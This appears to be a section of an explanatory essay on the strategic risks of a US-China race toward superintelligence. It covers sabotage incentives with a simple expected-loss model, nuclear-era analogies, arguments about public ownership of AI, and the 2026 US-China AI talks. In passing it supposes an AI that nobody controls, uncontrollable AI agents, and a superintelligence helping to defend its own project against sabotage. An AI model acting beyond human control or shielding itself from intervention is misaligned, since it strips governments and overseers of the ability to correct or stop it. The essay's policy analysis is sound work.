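*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. It adds that China doesn't appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. An American crash programme could therefore prompt China to start racing.

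The paper also criticises Aschenbrenner's argument for staying well ahead. He wanted the United States to use part of its lead for safety work and then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. For this to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell further behind, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and according to the paper, the Trump administration has shown little sign of that.

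### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage is a credible threat only if a government would actually carry it out. A simple way to think about the decision is that a government attacks if

b × q × L > w × W

Here b is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise dominate it, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and L is the loss from being dominated. The chance that sabotage leads to war is w, and W is the loss from that war.

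Suppose L is 100, W is 1,000 and w is 5%, so the expected loss from war is 50. If the project has a 50% chance of success and sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping it, an attack prevents an expected loss of 30, and the government holds back. If the project is certain to succeed, an attack prevents an expected loss of 60, and the government goes ahead. This fits the triple-risk paper's claim that an attack is most likely once a rival's AI is clearly going through an intelligence explosion. By then, however, that AI might be helping to defend the project, making sabotage less likely to work.

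Until then, officials may not believe the danger is real. The triple-risk paper predicts that many of them will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

Sabotage may also fail or only cause a delay. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. An AI project could be even harder to stop, because developers can keep copies of a model's weights in several places. Destroying its chips would do more lasting damage than deleting the weights. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in a 2025 essay that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work.

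Deciding what should trigger an attack is also difficult. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step, and no particular training run is obviously a bid for world domination. If governments leave the threshold vague, one of them may cross it by accident, and if they set it low, they might have to attack ordinary commercial data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want clear thresholds but list defining them among the hard problems the strategy has to solve.

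Finally, the threats could lead to war. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided against it even though China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The triple-risk paper cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable change in the balance of power. The two cases suggest that nobody can be sure how a government would react. The danger would be greatest around Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

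Leaving AI development to private companies doesn't remove the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues already describe the largest companies' efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects". But merging those efforts into one government project would make an attack more tempting, especially if the president announced the project as a way to beat China. Rivals would have less doubt about its purpose, and they could do more damage with one attack if most of its chips were in a single place.

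### Public ownership for other reasons

Many people who want public ownership of AI companies would want it even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Ackerman makes a safety argument when he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but the comparison doesn't settle who should own AI, because governments built those weapons and the United States used two nuclear bombs on cities. His democratic argument, that oligarchs shouldn't control AI, is stronger because voters can replace a government but not the head of a private company. That argument would be much weaker if the government ran the project in secret.

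The security expert Bruce Schneier made a more modest proposal in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*. He called for universities, non-profits or governments to build public AI models, with openness and political accountability, as a counterweight to corporate ones. This could give people an AI system that doesn't depend on advertising or profit. But it would leave private developers in place, so it wouldn't reduce the number of competitors in a race.

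Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes central control. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking the government first. He argues that competing companies try more ideas than a single planner, and that strict control of computing would threaten liberty because it would require a great deal of surveillance. Both arguments count against a government monopoly, but the first relies on trial and error, so it is weaker if a single mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible.

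Public ownership would also give taxpayers a share of the profits if AI takes over much of the economy's work. That is a reason for the government to own shares in AI companies, but it doesn't make their models safer. A government that depended on the income might be reluctant to slow development.

### Several governments acting together

If rival governments shared a project, each would have less reason to sabotage it. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores how governments might develop AGI together. Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue.

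In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the authority was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. A joint AI project between countries would face the same problem, because the leading country would have to share its technology before it could be sure the others had stopped their own projects.

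Sharing safety research would require much less trust. The triple-risk paper notes that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Similarly, neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence.

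Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident or specifies what each side would have to disclose.

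Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China talks on AI could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government would give up an advantage over the other by working on these problems.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents, but the Accord they signed isn't legally enforceable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries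 could manage.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent added that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this didn't appear in any written statement.

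Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology days before the meeting. Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether officials also held the separate round of AI talks due in November.

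None of these agreements limits how fast either country can develop AI. A company could start an intelligence explosion in its own data centre without using AI for any military decision, so the understanding reached in Shenzhen wouldn't apply. The incident channel might be more useful, particularly if governments start to threaten each other's projects. If a software fault ruined a Chinese training run, Beijing might suspect American sabotage. A quick denial from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.
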